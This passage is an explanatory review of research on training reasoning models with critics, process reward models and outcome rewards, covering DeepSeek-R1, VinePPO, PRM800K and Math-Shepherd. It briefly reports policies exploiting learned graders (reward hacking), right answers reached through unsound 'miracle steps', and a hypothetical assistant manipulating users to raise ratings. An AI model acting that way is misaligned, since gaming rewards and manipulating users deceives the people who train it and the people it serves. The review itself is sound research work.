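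*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) reduced the computation needed by sampling continuations at fewer points in each attempt. With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, it beat PPO and GRPO by 6 to 12 percentage points and VinePPO by a smaller margin. But the VinePPO experiments cut off every attempt at 1,024 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed up to 65,536 when training its reasoning models. Sampling continuations throughout attempts that long would take much more computation.

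### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, learned with GRPO from rewards for a correct final answer and the right format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 updates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first released in January 2025 and later revised, describes both models and gives different reasons for leaving out process reward models, search and PPO's critic.

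The January version raised three objections to process reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned grader finds ways to exploit it, so the trainer has to keep retraining the grader. The revision extends the third objection to all learned reward models for reasoning, including those that grade only the answer, and reports that DeepSeek observed the problem in large-scale training. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for more updates could lead to reward hacking.

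DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, in which a value model helps decide which paths to explore. According to the January version, text has far more possible continuations at each step than a board game. Limiting them left the model stuck with mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one good enough for the system to keep improving through its own searches.

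One objection to PPO's critic was that it used too many resources, and DeepSeek had introduced GRPO to simplify PPO and reduce its resource use. A supplement to the revised paper adds that when a model reasons at length, a partial solution is a poor guide to the final reward, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The supplement also reports that on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was at its common default of 0.95, but came close when λ was 1. The default setting is therefore responsible for part of the critic's bad reputation, although λ = 1, which also worked for VinePPO's baseline, is the setting that relies on the critic least.

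### Is this a lack of faith in deep learning?

In the November 2025 interview, Patel raised a version of these reasons with Sutskever. Patel said that the space of possible attempts is so wide that a model may not be able to learn the value of an unfinished one, and that in programming a model often has a wrong idea, goes back and changes something. Sutskever answered, "This sounds like such lack of faith in deep learning." Sutskever said it might be difficult but deep learning could do it, and fully expected value functions to be used in future, "if not already".

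The value of a prefix is still defined when the policy can go back and change something, because the value already includes the policy's chance of catching its mistakes, as with the prefix that ends in 280. Self-correction does make the value harder to estimate, since the critic has to account for how this particular policy behaves as well as whether the mathematics is right. It may also make the value less useful, because if the policy recovers from nearly everything, few steps change the chance of success by much.

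DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking applies only partly to critics. A process reward model changes the objective that the policy is trained to maximise, so the policy can gain by exploiting the model's errors. With λ = 1, a critic only provides a baseline to subtract from the real outcome, so an attempt that the critic overrates gets less credit for the same result. When λ is lower, the critic's errors do affect the credit until training on real outcomes corrects them.

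DeepSeek's experience shows that a reasoning model can do without a critic and that the critics of the time were hard to train, but not that the values are impossible to learn. Sutskever's answer was an expectation about what networks can learn, and he offered no experiment to support it. One way to test that expectation is to make the critic bigger.

### A critic that reasons before it answers

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Bringing Value Models Back* by training ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, Qwen3-8B-Base, so the policy did not change while the critics were learning. The large critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and the results varied a lot between random seeds.

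They suggest an explanation from complexity theory. An ordinary critic estimates a value in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have constructed tasks whose values take more consecutive steps to calculate than such a network can carry out, assuming that two complexity classes differ, as most theorists believe. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit, but adding parameters does not. The tasks are artificial, and the theory does not show that the limit applies to school mathematics. But the idea is plausible, because judging whether a half-finished solution will work may require working through some of it.

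Their *generative critic* is a language model that does so in words. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the policy and the policy's recent average success rate. The critic reasons about how hard the problem is, how capable the policy seems and whether the solution contains errors, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the trainer divides by ten. After practice on example reasoning from GPT-5, the critic itself learns by reinforcement. If its estimate is v and the real outcome is r, its reward is

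$$1 - (r - v)^2$$

This means an honest estimate earns the most on average. If the true chance of success is 0.6, an estimate of 0.6 earns an average of 0.76, while an estimate of 1.0 earns 0.60.

On new problems like those in its training, the generative critic's mean squared error was 0.053, against 0.067 for an ordinary critic. The typical errors were therefore about 0.23 and 0.26, though some of that is noise in the measured values. The improvement was greater on less familiar problems from the 2024 AIME, where the squared error fell by half. GPT-5 without this training did much worse, with a squared error of 0.129 even when given information about the policy. A very capable model could follow the mathematics and still fail to predict what an 8B model would do next, which supports the point about self-correction.

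Shan and colleagues also ran the same kind of ranking test that the VinePPO critics had failed, in which each critic must pick the best of several possible next segments.

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Both critics beat guessing, but even the better one misses the best of eight candidates two times in three.

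The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with the generative critic and, for comparison, with GRPO, RLOO and VC-PPO. RLOO, like GRPO, compares attempts with each other, while VC-PPO is a version of PPO that begins training its ordinary critic before the policy starts to learn. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO, 50.2% with GRPO and 49.9% with RLOO. Most of the gain came from two competition sets. On the 2024 AIME, the generative critic reached 30.0% and GRPO 26.5%, but on the 2025 AIME, GRPO scored a point higher.

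Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO, which is a lot for the critic's gain of about one and a half points. The critic's lead was still growing when training ended, so a longer run might justify the extra computation. But a fairer test would give GRPO the same amount of computation, not just the same number of updates.

### Repairing the ordinary critic

Other groups kept the single-pass critic and looked for faults in how trainers use it. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) combine several fixes in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They restrict the critic's output to the range of possible rewards, so it cannot predict a success rate of 1.3. They train it on final results rather than on its own later estimates. They leave the advantages on their original scale and adjust λ to the length of the attempt.

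The adjustment keeps the final result from losing its weight in the early credits of a long attempt. The length-adaptive rule, which Wei and colleagues also use, is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

where *H* is the length of the attempt and α sets how much the credit depends on the real outcome. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens and α = 0.5, λ is 0.9998. The final result then has a weight of about 14% even in the credit for the first token, and the weight stays near 14% if the attempt is ten times longer.

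With models of 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, these repairs consistently improved on a strong critic baseline. The method matched or beat group-comparison methods like GRPO with only one attempt per problem. Qi, Zhou and Lee compared the methods at equal numbers of attempts, which leaves out the computation and memory that the critic needs. They tested the method only on mathematics and on tasks with a grading rubric.

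They also tried giving the critic the reference answer, which is legitimate because only the policy has to work without it. An answer key written in advance does not depend on which token the policy chooses next, so it adds no bias, and a critic given the answer 320 can immediately identify 280 as wrong. The extra information helped on some tasks, but with little data the critic overfitted. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) gives the critic extra context that training has already produced, so it needs no outside expertise. *Start Classifying* (2026) instead trains the critic as a classifier that chooses among ranges of values, whereas the usual critic fits a single number.

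*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) traced some of PPO's instability to attempts that run into the length limit. Many trainers exclude these attempts when training both the policy and the critic. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts finish and 40 are right, a rate of 50% among finished attempts. If later only 50 of 100 finish and 30 are right, that rate rises to 60%, although the model solves fewer problems. Training only on finished attempts can reward this change. *EasyPPO* therefore keeps the cut-off attempts in the critic's training, while still excluding them from the policy's. It also gives less weight to problems with very noisy results, which can otherwise dominate the critic's updates.

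### Predicting the problem instead of the step

Two other methods from 2026 bring back the value function in a more limited role. They use it to estimate how likely the policy is to solve a given problem, and this estimate replaces GRPO's group average. They do not use it to evaluate the steps of an attempt.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, a method that predicts the policy's success rate from its own internal states. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and earlier research had found signs that these numbers reflect how hard a problem is for the model. POISE averages them over the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and adds measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. A linear formula converts these inputs into a prediction. Because the policy has already computed the inputs,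 the prediction takes almost no extra compute.

POISE makes two attempts at each problem and uses the internal states from each attempt to predict the baseline for the other. If it used an attempt's own states, the prediction could cancel the training signal. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1, and if its states revealed the success, the predicted baseline would also be 1. Subtracting the baseline from the reward would then leave no credit for the success.

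Making only two attempts also lets the trainer cover more problems. For a batch of *B* attempts, with *m* attempts at each problem, Choi and colleagues write the noise in the update as

$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b$$

where the first part comes from differences between attempts at the same problem and the second from differences between problems. With *B* fixed, eight attempts per problem make the second part four times as large as two do.

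POISE outperformed DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, when both were trained with equal compute on 92,000 problems from six fields, including mathematics, code and science. The policies were Qwen3-4B and a 7B model from the OLMo family. In a separate test on models of up to 120 billion parameters, POISE's predictions were at least as accurate as a full-sized critic's, and often more accurate. However, the critic's input was only the problem, while POISE also used information from an attempt. POISE still gives every token of an attempt the same credit, so the result provides little evidence about whether internal states can show which step went wrong.

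*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts success from the prompt alone, before the policy writes a response. Its input includes a list of problems the policy has recently tried and which ones it solved. A small language model turns the problems into numbers, and a network designed for predicting from tables uses them to estimate the policy's chance of solving a new problem. When the policy improves, the trainer updates the list and leaves V0 unchanged, whereas an ordinary critic would need more training.

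During GRPO training of three models, the researchers measured how well V0 distinguished problems the policy would solve from those it would not. Their metric was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. On the first pass through the data, V0 scored between 0.88 and 0.89, and an ordinary value model scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Over the whole training the gap was much smaller, and for Qwen3-4B it almost disappeared (0.904 against 0.898). V0's main advantage is that it works from the start. A trainer can use it to skip problems that the policy will always solve or always fail, which give GRPO no learning signal.

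### When is a critic worth having?

A poor critic can be worse than none. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, study the case λ = 1, where the critic only reduces noise, and show how to find out during training whether it is doing so. They compute explained variance from the actual rewards *G* and the critic's values:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - \hat{V})}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

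If the critic's explained variance is positive, subtracting its values leaves less noise than subtracting the batch average. If it is negative, the critic adds noise. Suppose the true values typically differ from their average by 0.1, and the critic's errors are typically 0.15. The critic may still rank prefixes correctly more often than not, but its errors are larger than the differences it is estimating, so the batch average would be a better baseline for training the policy.

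When Pan and colleagues trained a model with PPO on the puzzle game Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 updates, and the policy learned slowly and erratically. Using the average during the early updates helped, as did training the critic before the policy. Adding random noise to a good critic made the policy worse, which suggests that the poor critic had caused the problem.

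EVPO checks the critic's explained variance for each problem's attempts and uses the critic only when it is positive. A 7B model trained on mathematics scored 41.6% with EVPO, 37.9% with GRPO and 37.3% with PPO. On Sokoban and two other multi-step tasks, PPO did much better than GRPO, and EVPO beat both. Each figure is based on 32 test problems with 16 attempts at each, so the four-point gain in mathematics is suggestive at best. The check also cannot show whether a critic ranks steps well. The critics in the VinePPO paper had high explained variance over a whole dataset but ranked steps little better than chance.

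Wei and colleagues found another reason for the conflicting results: experiments differ in how many attempts go into each update. They compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their analysis asks how closely an update of *B* attempts points in the direction that would improve the policy fastest. On a scale where 1 is exact, the match is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

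Here ν measures the noise, and *c* is how good the direction would be with unlimited attempts. A critic that influences the credits tends to lower both. In an invented example, GRPO has ν = 1,000 and *c* = 1, and PPO has ν = 200 and *c* = 0.8. With 50 attempts per update, PPO scores 0.36 and GRPO 0.22. With 5,000, GRPO scores 0.91 and PPO 0.78. Their scores are equal at about 1,200 attempts.

The training runs followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3B model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update. With 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On long tasks in a computer terminal with a 4B model, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 attempts, and at 2,048 all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 attempts per update. If its much larger model behaved like the 3B one, a critic would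 have improved its mathematics results little.

Which method needs less computation also depends on the number of attempts per update. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 processor-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO reached the same accuracy as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The researchers also trained the critics in advance and let them see reference solutions or grading tests, and a critic without that help might do worse.

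It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from judging individual steps. In simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between PPO that used the critic lightly to compare neighbouring states and PPO with λ = 1. The critic seems to have helped in these tasks by reducing noise. GRPO's noise grew as attempts became longer, so it needed more attempts to match PPO. If language models behave the same way, critics will be most useful where attempts are long and take a lot of compute.

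### What the large laboratories use

DeepSeek has published that it used GRPO to train R1. In a late 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever, who had left OpenAI the year before, said only that OpenAI had "ostensibly" trained o1 by spreading the final score over every action. He also said that value functions "don't play a very prominent role in the things people do", which is an informed impression and not a description of any company's system.

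The new work on critics comes from universities and from companies such as Microsoft, Meituan and Scale AI. Most of the policies trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 30 billion. The experiments do not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use critics to train their leading models, or whether critics would still improve results at that scale.

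## Does grading every reasoning step beat grading only the answer?

A critic forecasts success, while process supervision uses grades of whether each step is correct. In most experiments so far, step grades improved a model's written reasoning more than its share of right answers, though one recent result suggests the opposite. The best-known experiment did not use the grades to train a policy.

### Two error rates for one set of problems

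Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison on a task in ordinary language in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems the model gets wrong. *Trace error* is the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters find at least one wrong step.

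The outcome-supervised model started out having seen only five worked examples. In each of several rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the trainer kept the ones with the right answer, and the model learned to imitate them. The process-supervised model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer.

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
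|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The answers were about equally good, and outcome supervision needed only 1 to 4 tokens of human labelling per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution. But nearly twice as many of its correct answers came from faulty steps. For example, when asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days, the model reached the correct answer, 12, using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

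The trace error rates are rough estimates, because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. For outcome supervision, the rate is 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough. For the human solutions, the rates are 4.8% and 18.0%.

Imitating good solutions doesn't give a model grades on its own steps, so Uesato and colleagues also trained two graders. They trained a *process reward model* on 1,560 of the model's solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. They trained an *outcome reward model* to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. To train the policy with the process reward model, they sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this until the solution was finished. The policy then learned to imitate that solution. With the outcome reward model,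 they instead picked the highest-scoring of 96 whole solutions.

All the policies in the next table first learned from the human solutions. In the last two columns, a reward model helped choose among 96 finished solutions.

| Further training | Error with a single solution | Error with a grader choosing | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right answers only | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
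| Outcome reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Process reward model | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first column shows only what the policy learned, and in it the human step grades barely beat a plain check of the answer. The outcome reward model did best, although nobody had labelled steps for it. It also helped the model that had never seen the human solutions. Training that model on right answers alone left a trace error of 12.4%, even with a grader choosing among its solutions, while training it on the outcome reward model's choices reduced this to 5.5%.

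This is probably because the outcome reward model had partly learned to grade steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for a network than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported a similar effect in language models that act as judges. The models were rewarded only for a correct final verdict, but they also got better at finding the first wrong step.

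### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used a stronger model (GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning), harder problems (from the MATH dataset) and far more labels. The labellers knew the final answer to each problem but did not see a reference solution. They marked each step of a model's solution positive if it was correct, reasonable and moved towards the solution, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For nearly all the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step.

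A process reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so the labellers mostly saw solutions that the current model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. In a separate test with simulated labels, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. The labellers' dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

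The process reward model learned to give the probability *p* that each step is correct, counting neutral steps as correct. The score of a solution with *T* steps is the probability that all of them are:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Multiplying the step probabilities slightly penalises long solutions. Five steps at 0.97 each give a score of 0.86, and twenty give 0.54. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product made almost no difference to the results.

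The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and the solution that the process reward model scored highest was right 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model's choice was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model's choice 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

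In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues used graders to rank finished solutions and, as they state in their paper, did not train the policy by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easier to misread. It attributes the result to "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which can suggest that the model solving the problems received those rewards, but only the grader learned from the step labels. The result is strong evidence that step labels make a better grader, but ranking a fixed set of solutions is a much less demanding test than training a policy against the grader.

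The two large graders had also been trained on different solutions. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small graders on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The grader trained on step labels did best, followed by the one trained on a single label per solution from the same process reward model, and then the one trained on automatic answer checks. So it helped to identify where the mistake was and to reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

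Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. When their two graders chose among the same model's solutions, the final-answer errors were 14.1% with step labels and 14.8% without. Lightman and colleagues attribute the small difference to too little data. In their own tests, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as labels were added. This explanation is consistent with the two studies' results, since Lightman and colleagues had labels on almost fifty times as many solutions as Uesato and colleagues.

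### One mistake in five steps

The counting problem from earlier (how many whole numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5?) shows what a learner can learn from each kind of supervision. Suppose a model solves it in five steps and goes wrong at step 3, where it needs to count the multiples of both 3 and 5.

In one version, it adds 3 and 5, takes every eighth number, and gets 600 ÷ 8 = 75, which leads to a wrong final answer of 355. In another, it takes half the difference between the two earlier counts and gets (200 − 120) ÷ 2 = 40. This rule is nonsense too, but 40 happens to be correct, so the final answer, 320, is also correct.

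| Step | Answer check if 355 | Answer check if 320 | Person marking the first mistake | Arithmetic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 600 ÷ 3 = 200 multiples of 3 | 0 | 1 | correct | pass |
| 2. 600 ÷ 5 = 120 multiples of 5 | 0 | 1 | correct | pass |
| 3. Gets the overlap from a false rule | 0 | 1 | wrong | pass |
| 4. 600 − 200 − 120 = 280 | 0 | 1 | no label | pass |
| 5. Adds the overlap back | 0 | 1 | no label | pass |

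When the answer is 355, the outcome reward counts against all five steps alike. The step labels show that the first two steps were fine and the third was not. If the process reward model gave the five steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90 (invented numbers), its score for the solution would be about 0.08.

When the answer is 320, the two kinds of supervision conflict. The outcome reward reinforces the false rule, and a model that learns it will fail on other problems. For example, the rule counts 50 multiples of both 2 and 3 up to 600, but there are 100. The human label doesn't change, because the step is wrong regardless of the answer.

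A fixed rule catches only the kinds of errors it checks for. The arithmetic is correct in both versions, so a program that only recalculates each line would accept both. A program that compares each number with a reference solution would reject 75 and accept 40.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Language models sometimes reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and this happens much more often on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found wrong steps in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Harder problems take more steps, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

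The measured rate of flawed reasoning also depends on the standard used. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 55.4% of right answers on GSM8K, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8. Different models are unlikely to explain the large gap between that result and the annotators' 3.5%. The annotators' figure is easier to interpret because each case is a step that somebody judged to be wrong.

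Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions by hand, using output from a Qwen3-4B model trained on outcome rewards. In some solutions, the model tested a few cases and declared a general rule. In others, it divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero, or relied on a numerical coincidence, like the false rule that gives 40. Others contained a "miracle step", where the correct result appears after a derivation that does not lead to it.

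Many miracle steps may occur because the model remembers the answer. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning first, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. An outcome reward is the same whether the model remembered the answer or derived it.

Stronger models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. They were tested on 32 questions chosen because every right answer from the small model had been unsound. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were unsound, much higher rates than they would be on ordinary problems. When Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a model that graded whole solutions against a list of criteria, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps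 because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

### Rewarding the share of correct steps

Recent experiments have put step grades into the reward itself. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward is the share of an attempt's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for attempts that run much too long. They compared this with an outcome reward and three mixtures of the two. They also examined the reasoning of three trained models on 45 questions.

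| Weight on process reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.73% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% | 61.10% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 57.40% | not given | not given |
| 10% | 49.30% | not given | not given |
| 0% (outcome only) | 53.75% | 40% | 77% |

Process rewards gave ten points more accuracy than outcome rewards. The abstract also reports higher step validity, but the measurements show the opposite. The model trained only on process rewards had the least valid reasoning of the three, and its length differed most from the reference. It also had the smallest share of matching steps, which it was trained to increase. The mixture with 90% process reward looks better overall, though on 45 questions the gap between 60% and 40% is only nine solutions.

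Partial credit is a better explanation for the gain in accuracy than feedback on which step was wrong. The model cannot get that feedback, because Palandye and colleagues add up the step grades into one number per attempt, and GRPO then gives every token in that attempt the same credit. They sampled five attempts per problem, and if the model's chance of success is 10%, all five fail 59% of the time. The model then learns nothing from an outcome reward, but a process reward can still favour the attempt that got furthest. Weak models have the most to gain from this because they fail all five attempts more often.

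Each figure also comes from a single training run. Palandye and colleagues attribute the dip at 10%, which fits no obvious pattern, to conflicting signals, but it may be ordinary variation between runs. If so, such variation could also account for much of the ten-point gap.

### Checking claims by rule

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *verifiable process supervision*, a method meant to let a program check reasoning steps without a reference solution. The model first learns from artificial examples to write its reasoning in a fixed format. In chess, it lists candidate moves and states for each whether it captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and the chance of winning. Because each claim has a predictable place, a simple program can find it and check it against the rules of chess or a strong chess engine's evaluation.

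During reinforcement learning, the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where *r* is the grade for one kind of claim, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its weight. The weights move during training towards the claims that the model still gets wrong. It soon learned to recognise checks, for example, so their weight dropped within 20 updates, while the weight on predicting the continuation kept growing.

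Kim and colleagues trained two models of 8 billion parameters on chess and Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. The GSM8K results were:

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic claims | Answer matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format examples only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome rewards | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then verifiable process supervision | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Grading each step did not improve accuracy here, but it greatly improved the reasoning. After training with grades on only the answer, 76.0% of the model's answers were right, but only 62.1% matched the conclusion of the reasoning before them. So on at least 13.9% of the problems, the model gave a right answer that its reasoning had not reached.

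The results in chess were similar. Both kinds of training raised the share of best moves from about 21% to between 53% and 55%. After training with outcome rewards, one of the two models chose the move it had rated highest only 31% of the time, down from 98%, compared with 98.5% after process supervision. The checks added little time, about 630 seconds per update instead of 610, because the researchers had run the chess engine on all the positions beforehand.

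These measures of reasoning are close to what training rewarded, so an improvement is unsurprising. Three language models also judged the process-supervised reasoning in chess to be better at equal accuracy, but the outcome-trained models in that comparison had not seen the format examples. As in the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, the grades for each attempt are combined into one total that shows the learner's reasoning was partly wrong, but not where.

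### Beyond small models and school mathematics

The models in these training experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, apart from DeepMind's in 2022. Some evidence suggests that outcome rewards do less harm to the reasoning of larger models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training, counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. The trained model did better regardless of how many attempts it had.

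This does not contradict Kim and colleagues. Suppose training raises the share of problems answered correctly from 35% to 60%, and the share answered correctly with sound reasoning from 30% to 45%. Sound solutions have become more common, but the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning has also risen, from 14% to 25%. Outcome rewards can be enough for someone who only wants more good solutions, but not for a teacher who has to trust the explanation.

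The gains in accuracy are less certain to carry over. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested step rewards computed from sampled continuations, using 1,668 training runs on six small models, with many repeats. On a 1.5B model, training with these rewards scored 1.5 points higher than outcome-only GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower with the same number of generated tokens, because the continuations used 91% of the tokens. Human labels and fixed rules don't require these extra tokens during training. Still, the small lead in repeated runs is a reason to be cautious about a ten-point lead from a single run.

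Fixed rules also need something to check against, such as the worked solutions in GSM8K or a chess engine that plays better than any person. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to tasks in which a model takes a series of actions, using a program that can solve the task to grade each action. The method works only where such a program exists. *EngTrace* (2025) found that even in engineering problems with known intermediate results, an arithmetic check and a model judge together caught fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

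Mathematics also suits outcome rewards, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards sound steps. Uesato and colleagues expected this link to be weaker in other domains, for example when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. The results in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* partly support this, since its judges improved less at finding the first error in agent tasks than in mathematics. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, even if every step it took was correct.

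## How can steps be graded without human labels?

OpenAI's labellers marked the steps of 75,000 solutions, which few research groups could pay for. A program can check almost any number of final answers, so most methods derive step grades from these checks. Some count how many continuations from each step reach a correct answer. Others train a grader on finished solutions in a way that also makes its scores for unfinished ones meaningful.

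### Counting successful continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they sample *N* continuations from the end of that step, using a language model they call the "completer". If *K* of them reach the known answer, the step can get either of two labels:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

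A process reward model (PRM) then learns to predict these labels. The trained PRM can grade new solutions without sampling any continuations, whereas VinePPO has to keep sampling them throughout the policy's training.

Suppose a policy is partway through the counting problem, and 2 of 8 continuations from that point reach the right answer, 320. The table shows three possible next steps, with invented counts.

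| Next step | Correct? | Successes before and after | Soft label | Hard label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out that 40 numbers are multiples of both 3 and 5 | yes | 2 → 6 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Restates the question | yes | 2 → 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtracts both counts and takes 280 for the answer | no | 2 → 1 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.125 |

Restating the question is correct but makes no progress. The hard label is the same for all three steps, because at least one continuation succeeded after each. The soft label differs between steps, but it also reflects how well the attempt was already going. If the policy restated the question after working out the overlap, the restatement would get a soft label of 0.75. Only the change in the count from before a step to after it shows what that step contributed.

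When the true success rate is near one half, an estimate from eight continuations is typically off by about 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates is typically off by about 0.25. Even the restatement would seldom leave the count at exactly 2, because two fresh samples of eight give the same count only 23% of the time if the true chance stays at 0.25.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, from May 2026, therefore trains a grader on the counts themselves. For each step, the grader outputs a chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which expresses how sure it is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a spread of belief over the possible chances from 0 to 1, with parameters *a* = μκ and *b* = (1 − μ)κ. Training raises the probability that this belief gives to the observed count:

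$$p(K \mid N, a, b) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B(K + a,\; N - K + b)}{B(a, b)}$$

where *B* is the Beta function. With μ = 0.5 and κ = 2, every chance is equally likely, so each of the nine possible counts out of 8 has a probability of 11%. A grader that is almost certain the chance is 0.5 gives 27% to a count of 4 but only 0.4% to a count of 0. It gains from being sure only where it can predict the counts well.

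The researchers tested this grader on mathematics problems with images by having it choose among 16 finished solutions. Discounting the scores it was unsure of raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard grader, depending on the underlying model. It found wrong steps about as well as the standard grader. They did not train a policy on its scores, so it is unknown whether giving less weight to the uncertain ones would improve training.

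### How good are the labels?

Noise averages out over a large dataset, but hard labels also have a systematic error. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in five, at least one of 4 continuations will succeed 59% of the time, and the wrong step gets a 1. This rises to 83% with 8 continuations and 99.9% with 32, so sampling more makes the error more common. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the completer has a 5% chance of finishing from a correct step, all 8 continuations fail 66% of the time, and the correct step gets a 0.

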